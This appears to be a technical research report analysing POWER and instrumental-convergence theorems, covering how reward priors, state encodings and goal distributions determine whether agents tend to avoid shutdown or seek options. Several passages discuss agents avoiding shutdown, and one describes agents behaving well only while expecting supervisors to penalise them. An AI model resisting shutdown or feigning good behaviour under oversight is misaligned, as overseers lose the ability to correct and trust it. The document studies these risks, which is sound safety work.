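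In the game CoinRun, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards with one another gives another reward function consistent with training. Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can't return to any state it saw in training and one available action shuts it down. They assume finitely many states and actions, non-negative rewards and a high discount factor.

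Suppose some training-compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice. In the model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect the reward of a recurrent state, one it can keep returning to, many times. If a patient agent prefers shutdown, the shutdown state must have the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown a bad choice without changing the agent's behaviour in training. Each recurrent state provides a different swap, so with $n$ suitable recurrent states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals do not favour shutdown.

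Suppose the agent in the two-door environment trains in another building and first reaches the fork after deployment, and a third door there now leads directly to shutdown. All six end states are recurrent, and the argument covers all of them when $\gamma$ is above 1/2, so at most 1/7 of the training-compatible goals favour shutdown. If the agent had trained in those end states, swapping their rewards could produce a goal inconsistent with its behaviour there, and the theorem would not apply.

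This version partly answers Thorstad's objection, because the theorem still applies to situations that training didn't cover, however carefully designers shape the agent's behaviour in training. But Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, so they still weight rewards equally, though only the rewards of unvisited states. They list this among their simplifying assumptions and ask for further work on how likely it is to hold.

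Equal weighting is easier to defend for the rewards of unvisited states, since training gives no direct evidence about them. But CoinRun gives a reason to doubt it even there. If an agent's goal were drawn uniformly from those rewards, the agent would go to arbitrary places in a new level. The CoinRun agent instead continued a regular pattern from training. Learning algorithms generalise systematically, and the forecast depends on whether the way they do so favours shutdown.

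Departures from equal weight could also make power-seeking more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would earn high reward, which would strengthen those goals. If this is right, power-seeking goals in the compatible set should get more weight than equal weighting gives them. The argument is a prediction about future systems, though, and doesn't give a value for $k$.

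### Guarding against the worst task

A designer can have good reason to treat goals equally without believing they are equally likely. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent that practises in an environment before it receives a reward function, which it then has to learn quickly to maximise. Practice helps because the environment's dynamics stay the same and only the reward changes.

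A learning procedure's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best procedure for the actual distribution of tasks. A designer who doesn't know that distribution can use a minimax criterion, which means choosing the procedure whose maximum regret across possible distributions is smallest.

Their exact result for goal-reaching tasks needs several assumptions. Moves are deterministic, episodes have a fixed length, and rewards are not discounted. The agent earns a reward only for being at the goal on the last step, and it is not told where the goal is. It explores with one fixed policy until an episode happens to end at the goal, then returns there in every later episode.

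Let $e(g)$ be the probability that exploration ends an episode at $g$. The agent then needs $1/e(g)$ episodes on average to find that goal. If goals have probabilities $p(g)$, the expected search time is

$$\sum_g \frac{p(g)}{e(g)}.$$

Gupta and colleagues use this expected search time as the regret. A designer who knows $p$ minimises it by making $e(g)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(g)}$, so that a goal four times as likely gets twice the visits. If the designer doesn't know $p$, the worst case is that the goal is always the state that exploration visits least. The expected search time is then 1 divided by the smallest $e(g)$, which is shortest when all states get equal visits. Uniform exploration therefore has the lowest worst-case regret in this class of procedures, and a designer can produce uniform exploration by training on uniformly sampled goals.

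The engineer's goal distribution, with 0.4 on each end state behind door A and 0.05 on each one behind door B, shows what this protection costs:

| How exploration divides its visits | Average episodes to find the engineer's goals | Average episodes to find the hardest goal |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among the six end states | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| In proportion to the goal probabilities | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| In proportion to their square roots | 4.7 | 9.7 |

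Copying the goal probabilities does no better on average than equal visits, and it leaves rare goals very hard to find. The square-root rule does better on average, but only if the engineer's figures are right. A designer who has no such figures, or doesn't trust them, can use equal visits, which take about 1.3 more episodes on average than the square-root rule but never more than six on average for any goal.

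Sampling goals uniformly is difficult in a large environment, so Gupta and colleagues instead train a policy that takes a random code as input, and reward it for ending in states that reveal which code it received. Under their assumptions, the ideal policy ends in a different state for each code and covers the final states evenly. In their experiments on robotic control, agents prepared without hand-designed tasks learned new tasks substantially faster than agents that started from scratch.

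Uniform practice can be a sensible choice even if users don't ask for the six end states equally often. Someone might ask for $a_1$ every day, but the designer couldn't have known that. The designer considers the worst case because of how bad it would be, however probable it is, so this reasoning doesn't help predict which goals an agent will actually have.

However, the choice does affect the agent. Uniform practice goals give room B twice the POWER of room A, as averaging over the engineer's orbit did. Here, the uniform distribution is a fact about the training run, so it doesn't need a principle of ignorance to support it.

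Uniform goals also depend on every delay being equally bad. Suppose that each episode spent searching for a goal behind door A incurs eight times the loss of one spent searching for a goal behind door B. The worst-case loss is then lowest when exploration visits each goal in proportion to its loss per episode, which means 0.4 for each of $a_1$ and $a_2$ and 0.05 for each of $b_1$ to $b_4$. The worst goal distribution the designer could face has the same figures, which are also the engineer's. A cautious designer with those losses would practise mostly behind door A, and under that goal distribution room A has the higher POWER.

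## How much an extra option adds under dense, sparse and single-goal rewards

Room B has twice the POWER of room A under uniform practice goals, but only a fifth more under independent uniform rewards. Both priors treat every end state alike and rank B above A, but the contrast is 0.33 under the first and 0.13 under the second. The contrasts differ because the priors differ in how many end states are good enough on a typical draw of the rewards.

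Suppose an agent can reach $n$ of the $N$ end states in an environment, and $\gamma$ is close to 1. As in the two rooms, the POWER of its starting state is the average of the highest of $n$ rewards. Turner and colleagues use this rule to compare an agent that knows how to reach three end states with one that knows how to reach five. For larger $n$, the result depends on the prior. The two-door figures in this section, and any others without a named source, are this report's own arithmetic.

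### Four priors

With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, one end state's reward is at most $v$ with probability $v$. The highest of $n$ independent rewards is at most $v$ only if all of them are, which has probability $v^n$. The average is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } n] = \int_0^1 (1 - v^n)\, dv = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Turner multiplies probabilities in the same way when the end states have different reward distributions. In one example, the agent chooses among three states. Two have uniform rewards, and the third has a reward that is at most $v$ with probability $v^2$. The probability that all three rewards are at most $v$ is therefore $v^4$, so POWER is 4/5, the same as with four uniform rewards. The third state counts as two options because its reward has the same distribution as the larger of two uniform draws.

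Standard normal rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they resemble the white-noise priors of zero-shot reinforcement learning. The expected maximum has no simple formula for general $n$. It is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56, for two draws and 1.03 for four, and for large $n$ it grows roughly like $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. (Turner and colleagues require bounded rewards to make sure that the average exists, but with finitely many normal rewards it exists anyway.)

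Rewards can also be sparse. If each end state independently has reward 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, the agent gets no reward only when all $n$ end states have reward 0, so POWER is $1-(1-q)^n$.

In the single-goal case, exactly one of the $N$ end states has reward 1, and each end state is equally likely to be the goal. POWER is then $n/N$.

The table gives both rooms' POWER under each prior, first with the usual 2 and 4 end states and then with 10 and 100.

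| Prior | A (2) | B (4) | Contrast | A (10) | B (100) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Standard normal | 0.56 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| Pays 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| One uniformly drawn goal | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The normal row isn't directly comparable with the others, because standard normal rewards have more than three times the standard deviation of uniform ones. Dividing each contrast by the standard deviation of one end state's reward puts them on a common scale. For 2 against 4 end states, this gives 0.46 for uniform rewards, 0.47 for normal, 0.51 for sparse and 0.89 for a single goal. The three independent priors give almost the same result in the small environment.

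They differ widely in the large one, where the same figures are 0.28, 0.97, 1.16 and 8.6. The 8.6 is so large partly because any one of 110 end states almost always gives a reward of 0, which makes the standard deviation of its reward small.

### A good option or the right one

An extra option helps only when it beats everything the agent could already reach. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the $n$th option has a $1/n$ chance of doing this, and the margin tends to be small when it does. Under uniform rewards, the $n$th option adds $1/(n(n+1))$ on average, which is 1/6 for the second option, 1/20 for the fourth and about 1/10,000 for the hundredth.

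Normally distributed rewards have no upper limit, so the curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The second option adds 0.56 and the fourth adds 0.18. Going from 10 options to 100 adds 0.97 in total, or about 0.01 per option.

Under sparse rewards, the $n$th option adds $q(1-q)^{n-1}$, because it helps only if the first $n-1$ all give 0 reward. Once $n$ is well above $1/q$, the agent nearly always has a rewarding end state already and gains nothing from a second.

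With a single goal, by contrast, options never duplicate one another, because a goal at the new end state can't also be at an old one. Each new option therefore adds the full $1/N$, however many options there already are.

Sparse rewards fall between the dense and single-goal cases, depending on how many rewarding end states the agent can expect to have within reach. With $q = 0.1$ and 100 end states, it can expect ten, and further options add almost nothing. With $q = 0.001$, POWER rises from 0.010 with ten end states to 0.095 with a hundred, close to the tenfold increase under a single goal. A prior with independent rewards can therefore behave like a single-goal distribution if rewards are rare enough relative to the number of reachable end states.

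To vary the number of acceptable outcomes, suppose that $k$ of the six end states give a reward of 1, with every set of $k$ equally likely.

| End states that pay 1 | POWER of room A | POWER of room B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first and last rows show Tarsney's hard-to-please and easy-to-please agents. The agent that accepts any of five outcomes gains nothing from the extra options behind door B, since either room is sure to contain an outcome it accepts.

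Room B is the better room equally often under uniform rewards and under a single goal, so the contrast comes from how much better it is. With 10 end states in room A and 100 in room B, the best of all 110 rewards is in room B with probability 91% under any continuous prior that draws the rewards independently from one distribution. A single goal is there with the same probability. But an agent stuck in room A with uniform rewards still has a best option worth 0.91 on average, only 0.08 less than in room B. With a single goal, it gets nothing 91% of the time. Turner and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe the probability of being optimal as measuring "median" optimal value, whereas POWER depends on the mean.

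Some measures of control don't use a reward prior. One is empowerment, from information theory, which is the most information an agent's actions can convey about what it will observe a fixed number of steps later. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about at that step, so going from 10 possible observations to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10.

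An exponential reward prior with mean 1 gives nearly the same curve, because the expected maximum over $n$ options is $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$, which grows like the natural logarithm of $n$. So a ranking without the prior still depends on an assumption about how much extra options are worth. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the agent's discount factor.

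### Small contrasts are fragile

Turner bounds the error in estimating POWER by sampling $m$ reward functions, solving each one and averaging the results. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error of $\varepsilon$ or more has probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$.

Two rooms will be ranked correctly if each estimate is off by less than half the difference between the rooms' true values. For the rooms with 10 and 100 end states, with a 5% chance of failure allowed for each estimate, the bound requires 1,125 sampled reward functions under the uniform prior and 12 under the single-goal prior. The bound is conservative, but the ratio roughly shows how much harder the comparison is under the uniform prior.

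A ranking based on a small contrast is also more vulnerable to a mistake about the prior. Turner proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1, replacing one prior with another changes a state's POWER by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. In the worst case, one room gains that much while the other loses it, so the ranking holds if the share is below half the contrast. In the large environment, the ranking is therefore guaranteed for shares up to 0.41 under a single goal, but only up to 0.04 under uniform rewards.

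If the prior is a mixture, POWER is the weighted average of its values under the components. Suppose nine tasks in ten have uniform rewards and one in ten has a single goal. The difference in POWER between a state that can reach 10 end states and one that can reach 100 is then 0.15, and the single-goal tasks account for more than half of it. A small share of tasks that few end states satisfy can therefore add more to the advantage of having many options than a much larger share of easier tasks.

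### Mean reward and choice

All four priors give every end state the same mean reward. Otherwise, a state could have high average value for reasons unrelated to its options.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts a 2007 result to show that if an agent never learns its reward function, the policy with the highest expected return is the one that is optimal for the mean reward function $\bar{R}$, which gives each state its average reward.

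Average optimal value assumes that the agent does learn the reward function, and Turner calls the resulting gain the value of reward information. It is never negative, because

$$V^*_{\bar{R}}(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^\pi_R(s)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[\max_\pi V^\pi_R(s)\right] = V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s).$$

An agent that chooses its policy after learning the reward function can always follow the policy it would have chosen beforehand, and for some reward functions it knows a better one. Average optimal value is therefore the optimal value for the mean reward, which is a floor, plus what the agent gains by knowing the rewards before it chooses. POWER splits the same way.

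| Prior | Floor, A | Choice, A | POWER, A | Floor, B | Choice, B | POWER, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Standard normal | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Pays 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| One uniformly drawn goal | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Uniform, with 0.5 added behind door A | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
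| The engineer's goal distribution | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In the first four rows the floors are equal, so the contrast comes entirely from choice. In the fifth row, each reward behind door A is 0.5 higher. This gives room A a POWER of 1.17, compared with 0.80 for room B, even though the options haven't changed and choice is still worth more in B. Someone who saw only the two totals could easily conclude that A had more options.

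A much smaller bonus would have been enough to put room A first. With uniform rewards, any bonus above 0.13 does this. With 10 end states against 100, the threshold is only 0.08, so a slight difference in average reward outweighs a tenfold difference in options. After a bonus of 0.5, the fork has POWER 1.18, so having door B as well as door A adds less than 0.02.

Differences in spread can also reverse the ranking. POWER scales with the rewards, so a choice between two options can be worth more than a choice among four if their rewards vary enough. If the rewards behind door A are uniform between −1 and 2, their mean is still 0.5, but their range is three times as wide as before. The better of two such rewards averages 1.0, which beats room B's 0.80 without raising the minimum reward.

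The engineer's goal distribution, which puts its two likely goals behind door A, combines both effects. Learning the goal raises an agent's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 in room A, but only from 0.05 to 0.20 in room B. Room A therefore leads by 0.35 on the floor and by another 0.25 on choice. Subtracting the floor separates choice from average reward, but it doesn't recover the number of options, because choice adds most among goals the prior makes likely.

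*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a game in which an AI system starts acting before it knows the true reward function and learns it later. The system's best behaviour balances average reward against POWER, and how much weight each gets depends on the probability of learning the true reward function at each step.

A simplified version works for the two doors. Suppose that after entering a room, the agent has probability $p$ of learning its reward function before it picks an end state. Otherwise it picks without knowing the rewards and gets the mean on average. Under uniform rewards, room A is worth $0.5 + 0.17p$ and room B $0.5 + 0.30p$. At $p = 0.5$, a bonus of 0.07 behind door A cancels B's advantage, and at $p = 0$, any bonus makes A better.

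### POWER in gridworlds

Harris and a co-author measured POWER experimentally in *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, a sequence of posts that begins with single agents and moves on to several agents sharing an environment. Their environments are gridworlds, grids of square cells where the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay still. For each grid, they sampled reward functions by drawing every cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They found the optimal policy for each reward function with value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates a state's value from those of the states it leads to. They then averaged each state's optimal values across the reward functions to get its POWER.

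In a maze with $\gamma = 0.01$, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Cells of the same kind had roughly equal POWER wherever they were. This fits Turner's proof that as $\gamma$ approaches 0, POWER becomes the expected reward of the best available next step. For uniform rewards, that is 2/3 at a dead end, where the agent can leave or stay, 3/4 in a corridor, where it has three choices, and 4/5 at a three-way junction, where it has four.

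At $\gamma = 0.99$, POWER was instead concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze, and many local junctions no longer stood out. Harris and his co-author compare two junctions with the same number of available moves. From the first, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the far corner, while from the second no cell is more than 7 steps away. A short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, but a far-sighted agent has more at the second. They found the same shift in an irregular grid of 220 cells. They suggest that several far-sighted agents might compete for the same few central cells, though experiments with one agent can't settle that.

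"Concentrated" here describes how POWER in each cell compares with the others, not how large the differences are. The agent can get from any cell to any other in these grids, and Turner proves that every state in such environments has equal POWER at $\gamma = 1$. In the animation that steps through the discount factors, each frame's colours run from its own lowest POWER to its highest, so a frame can show a sharp peak even when the values are close together.

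The experiments varied the layout and the discount factor, but all the single-agent results use the same uniform prior over rewards. They show how POWER depends on an agent's position and discount factor, but not how much of the pattern is due to that prior.

In the smallest grid, 3 by 3, the agent has five choices at the centre, counting staying put, and three in a corner. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, uniform rewards give the centre a POWER of 0.83 and the corner 0.75. If the prior instead drew one goal uniformly from the nine cells, the values would be 0.56 and 0.33, and the difference between them would be nearly three times as large.

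The centre's advantage over the corner nearly disappears when the agent is patient. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the single-goal prior gives 0.996 at the centre and 0.989 in the corner. Because the two cells are only two steps apart, no prior with rewards between 0 and 1 could make these figures differ by more than 0.02. A gridworld with one-way doors would be a much better test of the reward prior, because larger differences between cells could then remain at high $\gamma$.

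## What counts as a separate option

Room A has two end states and room B has four only because the example describes them that way. Suppose the agent sets a lamp at $a_1$ to one of ten colours as it arrives, the colour never changes afterwards, and nobody cares about the lamp. If an engineer includes the colour in the description of the state, $a_1$ becomes ten end states and room A leads to 11. Under independent uniform rewards, the $n/(n+1)$ formula then gives room A a POWER of 0.92, while room B still has 0.80 (own arithmetic, like the other two-door figures below).

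The independent uniform prior is neutral only relative to the list of states someone chooses, although Turner and colleagues' name for it, the maximum-entropy distribution, suggests neutrality. A uniform goal distribution has the same problem. Room A's POWER rises from 0.33 to 0.73 when the list has 15 end states instead of six.

The orbit theorems also give the opposite result for the new list. Room A now contains a copy of room B's options, so it has at least as much POWER as room B for most priors over that list. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two lists allow different sets of reward functions.

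The fork keeps its place when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because splitting room A's end states also splits the fork's.

### Rewards that move together

The lamp changes the ranking because an independent prior gives each colour its own reward. If the ten copies of $a_1$ always share one reward, room A returns to 0.67, no matter how finely we describe the lamp.

Who picks the colour also matters. Suppose chance picks it instead of the agent, with all ten colours equally likely and each colour still having its own reward. Going to $a_1$ is then worth the average of ten draws, which is usually close to 0.5. If that average is $m$, the better of $m$ and the reward at $a_2$ (one uniform draw) is $(1+m^2)/2$ on average. Averaging this over $m$ gives 0.63, so the nine extra end states have lowered Room A's POWER.

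At the other extreme, all the end states behind a door could have the same reward, for instance if every task only requires being in the right half of the building. Each room then offers a single draw, so A and B tie at 0.50.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these. Standard normal rewards make the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that any two rewards behind the same door have correlation $r$. Each reward is then the sum of a part that all of them share and a part of its own, and the agent's choice affects only the second part. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws,

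$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } n] = \sqrt{1-r}\; m_n.$$

At $r = 0.75$, the difference in value between the rooms is 0.23, half of the 0.47 for independent rewards. If only room B's rewards are correlated, its four options are worth less than room A's two independent ones when $r$ exceeds about 0.70.

The environment can also produce correlation. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay in one state or alternate between it and a second state where it can't stay. Under independent uniform rewards, their formula gives a POWER of 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, compared with 1/2 for a state with no exit and 2/3 for a free choice between two states. Alternating earns the average of the two states' rewards, and staying earns one of those same rewards, so alternating is only partly a separate option.

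An extra state adds to POWER only to the extent that its reward can differ from the rewards the agent can already reach. The number of states is therefore at best a proxy for how many different rewards the prior allows among them.

The objection about Dreamland relies on the same point, since its states are so similar. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also describes a shutdown-seeking agent that values shutdown at 3, each of two lasting states in a left-hand room at 2, and each of two lasting states in a right-hand room at 1. Thorstad grants that most reassignments of these values would make the agent avoid shutdown. If we shuffle the five values over the five states, shutdown gets the 3 one time in five. But this agent doesn't distinguish between the states within a room. If we shuffle its three values over shutdown and the two rooms, shutdown gets the 3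 one time in three. Most reassignments still make the agent avoid shutdown, but the majority falls from 4:1 to 2:1.

### Rewards built from features

Turner extended the power theorems to rewards that designers write in practice, such as points for eating dots in Pac-Man or for solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. The reward is a weighted sum of observed features, $R(s) = \phi(s)\cdot z$, where the vector $\phi(s)$ describes the state and $z$ holds the weights. Permutations shuffle the weights instead of the rewards of individual states, which removes most of the implausible relabellings.

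The tendency towards option-rich states can get stronger as a result. In one of Turner's gridworlds, the agent can go left or right. On the left it can stay on a triangle or a blank cell, and on the right it can stay on a circle, a star or a blank cell. If every cell can have its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that going right is at least as good for half of each orbit, because the three end states on the right contain just one separate copy of the two on the left. If the reward depends only on the shape, the two blank cells are interchangeable. That leaves one shape on the left and two on the right, so the guaranteed share rises to two thirds.

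Defining reward over features can also weaken the tendency. If the only two features are being alive and being dead, swapping their weights turns every reward function that favours life into one that favours death, so the orbits split evenly between the two. Turner notes that with a separate reward for each state, the reward functions favouring life in the same environment might outnumber those favouring death by 1,000 to 1 or more.

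The extension requires that swapping two states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping the features' labels. The shapes satisfy this condition, but map coordinates may not. Suppose the reward is $z_1 x + z_2 y$, and that going left leads to the points $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$ while going right leads to $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. No relabelling of $x$ and $y$ turns one side into the other, even though the two sides look equally good. If both weights are $-1$, the agent goes left, and it still goes left after the weights are swapped because they are equal. A prior that makes every pair of weights as likely as its negative does treat the two sides alike, but that symmetry comes from the prior and can't be obtained by permuting features.

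Even where the permutations exist, someone has to judge which reward weights are plausible. Turner discusses an agent trained on the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, he expects successful training to produce an agent that gathers that resource and avoids being wiped out. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and then has no incentive to avoid losing.

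One reader objected that an agent with a large starting stock might have to cripple its opponent before it could safely get rid of everything. Turner replied that he was assuming a fixed opponent and the game's normal starting resources, and that other games could well give a different answer. So the answer depends on the details of the game as well as the sign of the weights.

Features can do more than change which room has higher POWER in a majority of cases. Suppose rewards depend only on colour, and that $a_1$ is red, $a_2$ is blue and all four end states behind door B are red. Room A then offers every colour that room B does, plus blue. Its POWER is therefore at least as high as room B's under every prior over colours, even though the agent can reach twice as many end states from room B. With independent uniform rewards for the two colours, POWER is 0.67 in room A and 0.50 in room B.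 The same containment argument put the fork above the rooms, but here it applies to sets of colours rather than sets of states.

### Rewards over whole histories

Describing states by their features makes states with the same features count as one option. The opposite choice is to let the agent's goal depend on everything that has happened, so that every distinct history counts as a separate outcome.

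A small version of one of Turner's examples shows the effect. An agent watches a black-and-white image of four pixels for ten steps. On each step it flips one pixel or leaves the image alone. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, the image freezes for the rest of the episode, which represents shutdown. The table compares starting with the first pixel and starting with the second, when each outcome's utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The figures are this report's own calculations.

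| What the utility can depend on | Outcomes after freezing | Outcomes after flipping the second pixel | Average utility of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last image, and whether it is frozen | 1 | 16 | 0.50 against 0.94 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 1,953,125 | 0.50 against 1.00 |
| The images and the agent's actions | 1,953,125 | 1,953,125 | 1.00 against 1.00 |

In the second row, the agent has five choices on each of the nine remaining steps, and each sequence of choices produces a different sequence of images. The reward functions that favour keeping control outnumber those that favour freezing by nearly two million to one. In the third row, the agent can still press buttons after the image freezes, and a utility function can reward it for pressing them in a particular order. The two sets of options are now the same size, so exactly as many relabelled utility functions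 favour freezing as favour keeping control. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a typical utility function of this kind would look like random twitching.

Critics have used this against the theorems. Turner's post *MDPs are not subjective* (an MDP is a Markov decision process) quotes a critic who imagines a student recording every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, the environment becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and all its states have equal POWER.

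We can also add a log of the agent's button presses to the two-door example. Suppose the agent presses one of four buttons on every step, even in an end state where the buttons do nothing, and the log closes after three presses, counted from when the agent enters the room. There are then 64 possible logs behind each door. If each log's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, both rooms have a POWER of 0.98.

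In a forum exchange, Turner accepted this result but not the conclusion a critic drew from it. The critic argued that an unread log is a tiny part of the world, so adding one can't remove a real tendency for capable agents to seek resources. Turner replied by carrying the original rewards over into the logged environment. None of them depends on the log, so all histories that end in the same place have the same reward, and the agent behaves exactly as before. The tendency disappears only if the prior also spreads evenly over every possible log.

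In the two-door environment, the earlier contrast returns when the 64 logs behind each door again share two rewards in room A and four in room B. The critic proposed weighting reward functions by how likely an AI system is to pursue them, probably with a simplicity prior. Turner, too, expected the goals that people want to give agents to be structured enough for the tendency to survive. By this point the two disagreed less about the mathematics than about which prior "most goals" should refer to.

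They did disagree about whether a log is special. The critic suggested that security camera footage does the same job. Turner replied that a camera stops recording the agent's choices once somebody has destroyed the agent, whereas the imagined log continues. That answers the camera example, but physics provides a stronger one. If the dynamics are reversible and the state includes every detail of the world, each sequence of actions leads to a different state, and Turner grants that this is essentially the case in the table's third row. Assigning rewards independently to states described atom by atom would therefore remove the tendency even without a log.

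### Whether the agent's encoding settles the count

Turner's main reply is that the list of states isn't up to whoever is analysing the agent. A trained policy takes some input, such as a game screen or a camera image, and returns an action. *MDPs are not subjective* argues that the way these inputs and actions are encoded, together with the dynamics of the task, determines the MDP model.

He considers the suggestion that being caught by a ghost in Pac-Man is actually 5 googolplex different end states. He says this is a false claim about the encoding. It would also imply that people could write reward functions that distinguish between all those end states, in which case optimal agents really would tend to die immediately.

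This rules out purely imaginary copies, because the lamp can add nine end states to room A only if it shows up in the agent's input. But lamps often do show up. An agent with a camera receives colours, shadows and the time on the wall clock, and each combination is a different input.

Turner's version of Pac-Man has a "game over" screen that shows the final configuration. Each way of dying therefore leads to its own end state, and an agent that survives for now keeps many different deaths among its options. If the screen were blank, all deaths would lead to the same end state. Being caught on the next move leads to a single end state under either design, so the result about avoiding immediate death holds for both. It is less clear whether most reward functions favour staying alive for good, because the screen changes how many end states are deaths.

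The reply also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that what happens next depends only on that state and the current action. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the real world isn't fully observable. An agent that sees only part of it has to remember earlier observations, and someone must decide which differences between histories belong in the state.

Even a fixed encoding only limits which distinctions rewards can make, and how many of those distinctions tasks actually use depends on the reward prior. For example, a reward function over million-pixel camera images could assign a separate reward to each of an astronomical number of images, but no designer would write such a function.

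### Whether learned features settle it

The agent might be able to learn the right description for itself. *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, a forum discussion, describes features as a mapping from histories to states, which an algorithm could learn and then combine with methods for finite environments. It adds that there may be no finite set of states that preserves the exact dynamics, but that an algorithm that works with approximate models does not need one. The number of options would then depend on how coarse an approximation the algorithm allows.

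A learning algorithm also needs a criterion for which differences to keep, and in the two-door environment the ranking of the rooms depends on that criterion. If the algorithm merges states that have the same future dynamics, whatever they look like, all six end states become one, because the agent can only stay where it is in each of them, and the rooms tie at 0.50. If it keeps whatever helps to predict the next camera image, it keeps the colour of the lamp, so with independent rewards room A has 11 options again and leads by 0.92 to 0.80.

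A third criterion is to keep whatever helps to predict reward on the training tasks. If no task involves the lamp, its colour can drop out, which gives the original 0.67 and 0.80 when the tasks distinguish the six end states. This is probably the most sensible answer of the three, but it gets there by using the distribution of training tasks. Learned features can pass on a designer's choice of reward prior in this way, and often usefully, but they can't replace it. (Zero-shot methods make the choice in practice when they learn features without rewards or assume that similar states have similar rewards.)

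Turner has since become much more critical of his early work on this. He now thinks it was a mistake to treat reward functions as an agent's goals, since training mostly uses reward to update the network. He still finds the theorems interesting when they describe goals that an agent represents internally, in the concepts it uses for planning.

On that reading, the number of options behind door A depends on whether trained agents' goals ever distinguish a red lamp from a blue one, not on the camera or the designer's feature list. An experimenter could train agents on many different tasks, then change only the lamp's colour and check whether any agent chooses differently. If none does, even on tasks unlike those in training, there is little reason to count the ten colours as more than one option.

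## How the goal distribution enters a learned value function

An agent trained to reach any goal on command learns a value $V(s,g)$ for each pair of a state and a goal. None of these values depends on the goal distribution. For example, the best route from room A to $a_1$ and its value are the same however often $a_1$ is the goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues point this out in an appendix that extends their results to arbitrary goal distributions. The distribution mainly affects the average of the values over goals.

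In the two-door environment, with values on the same scale as POWER and $\gamma$ close to 1, $V(A,a_1)$ is 1 and $V(A,b_1)$ is 0. These values are the same whether the engineer picks $a_1$ for 40% of practice episodes or for 1%. If an agent has learned the value of every state-goal pair exactly, its values therefore don't depend on the goal distribution, and averaging them over goals requires weights from another source.

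Exact learning is possible in small environments. In *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) consider a table with one entry per pair of states. Temporal-difference learning updates each entry by moving it towards the current reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. For a fixed policy, they report that this converges under almost any method of choosing pairs, if the method picks every pair infinitely often and the learning rates are suitable. Practice on $a_1$ changes only the entries for $a_1$, so it can't distort the entries for $b_1$.

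But training runs are finite. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and each update moves it a tenth of the way to the correct value (own arithmetic, like the other two-door figures below). After 100 practice goals in each room, drawn from the engineer's distribution, an entry for $a_1$ has had about 40 updates and an entry for $b_1$ about five. The table then gives 0.99 for reaching $a_1$ from room A and only 0.41 for reaching $b_1$ from room B. Averaging equally over the six goals gives 0.33 for room A and 0.27 for room B, which is the wrong order. After 1,000 practice goals, room B's average is 0.66, close to the correct 0.67. The entry for a goal that never comes up in training stays at its initial value.

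### Predicting value without seeing the goal

A neural network uses the same weights for many goals, so the goal distribution can affect its estimates in other ways. The extreme case is a network that can't see the goal at all. Under squared error, its best prediction at each state is the mean of the values it trains on there:

$$b(s) = \sum_g p(g \mid s)\, V(s,g).$$

We call this the goal-blind mean. A real network does receive the goal, but its estimates may stay close to this mean early in training, or for goals it can't yet distinguish.

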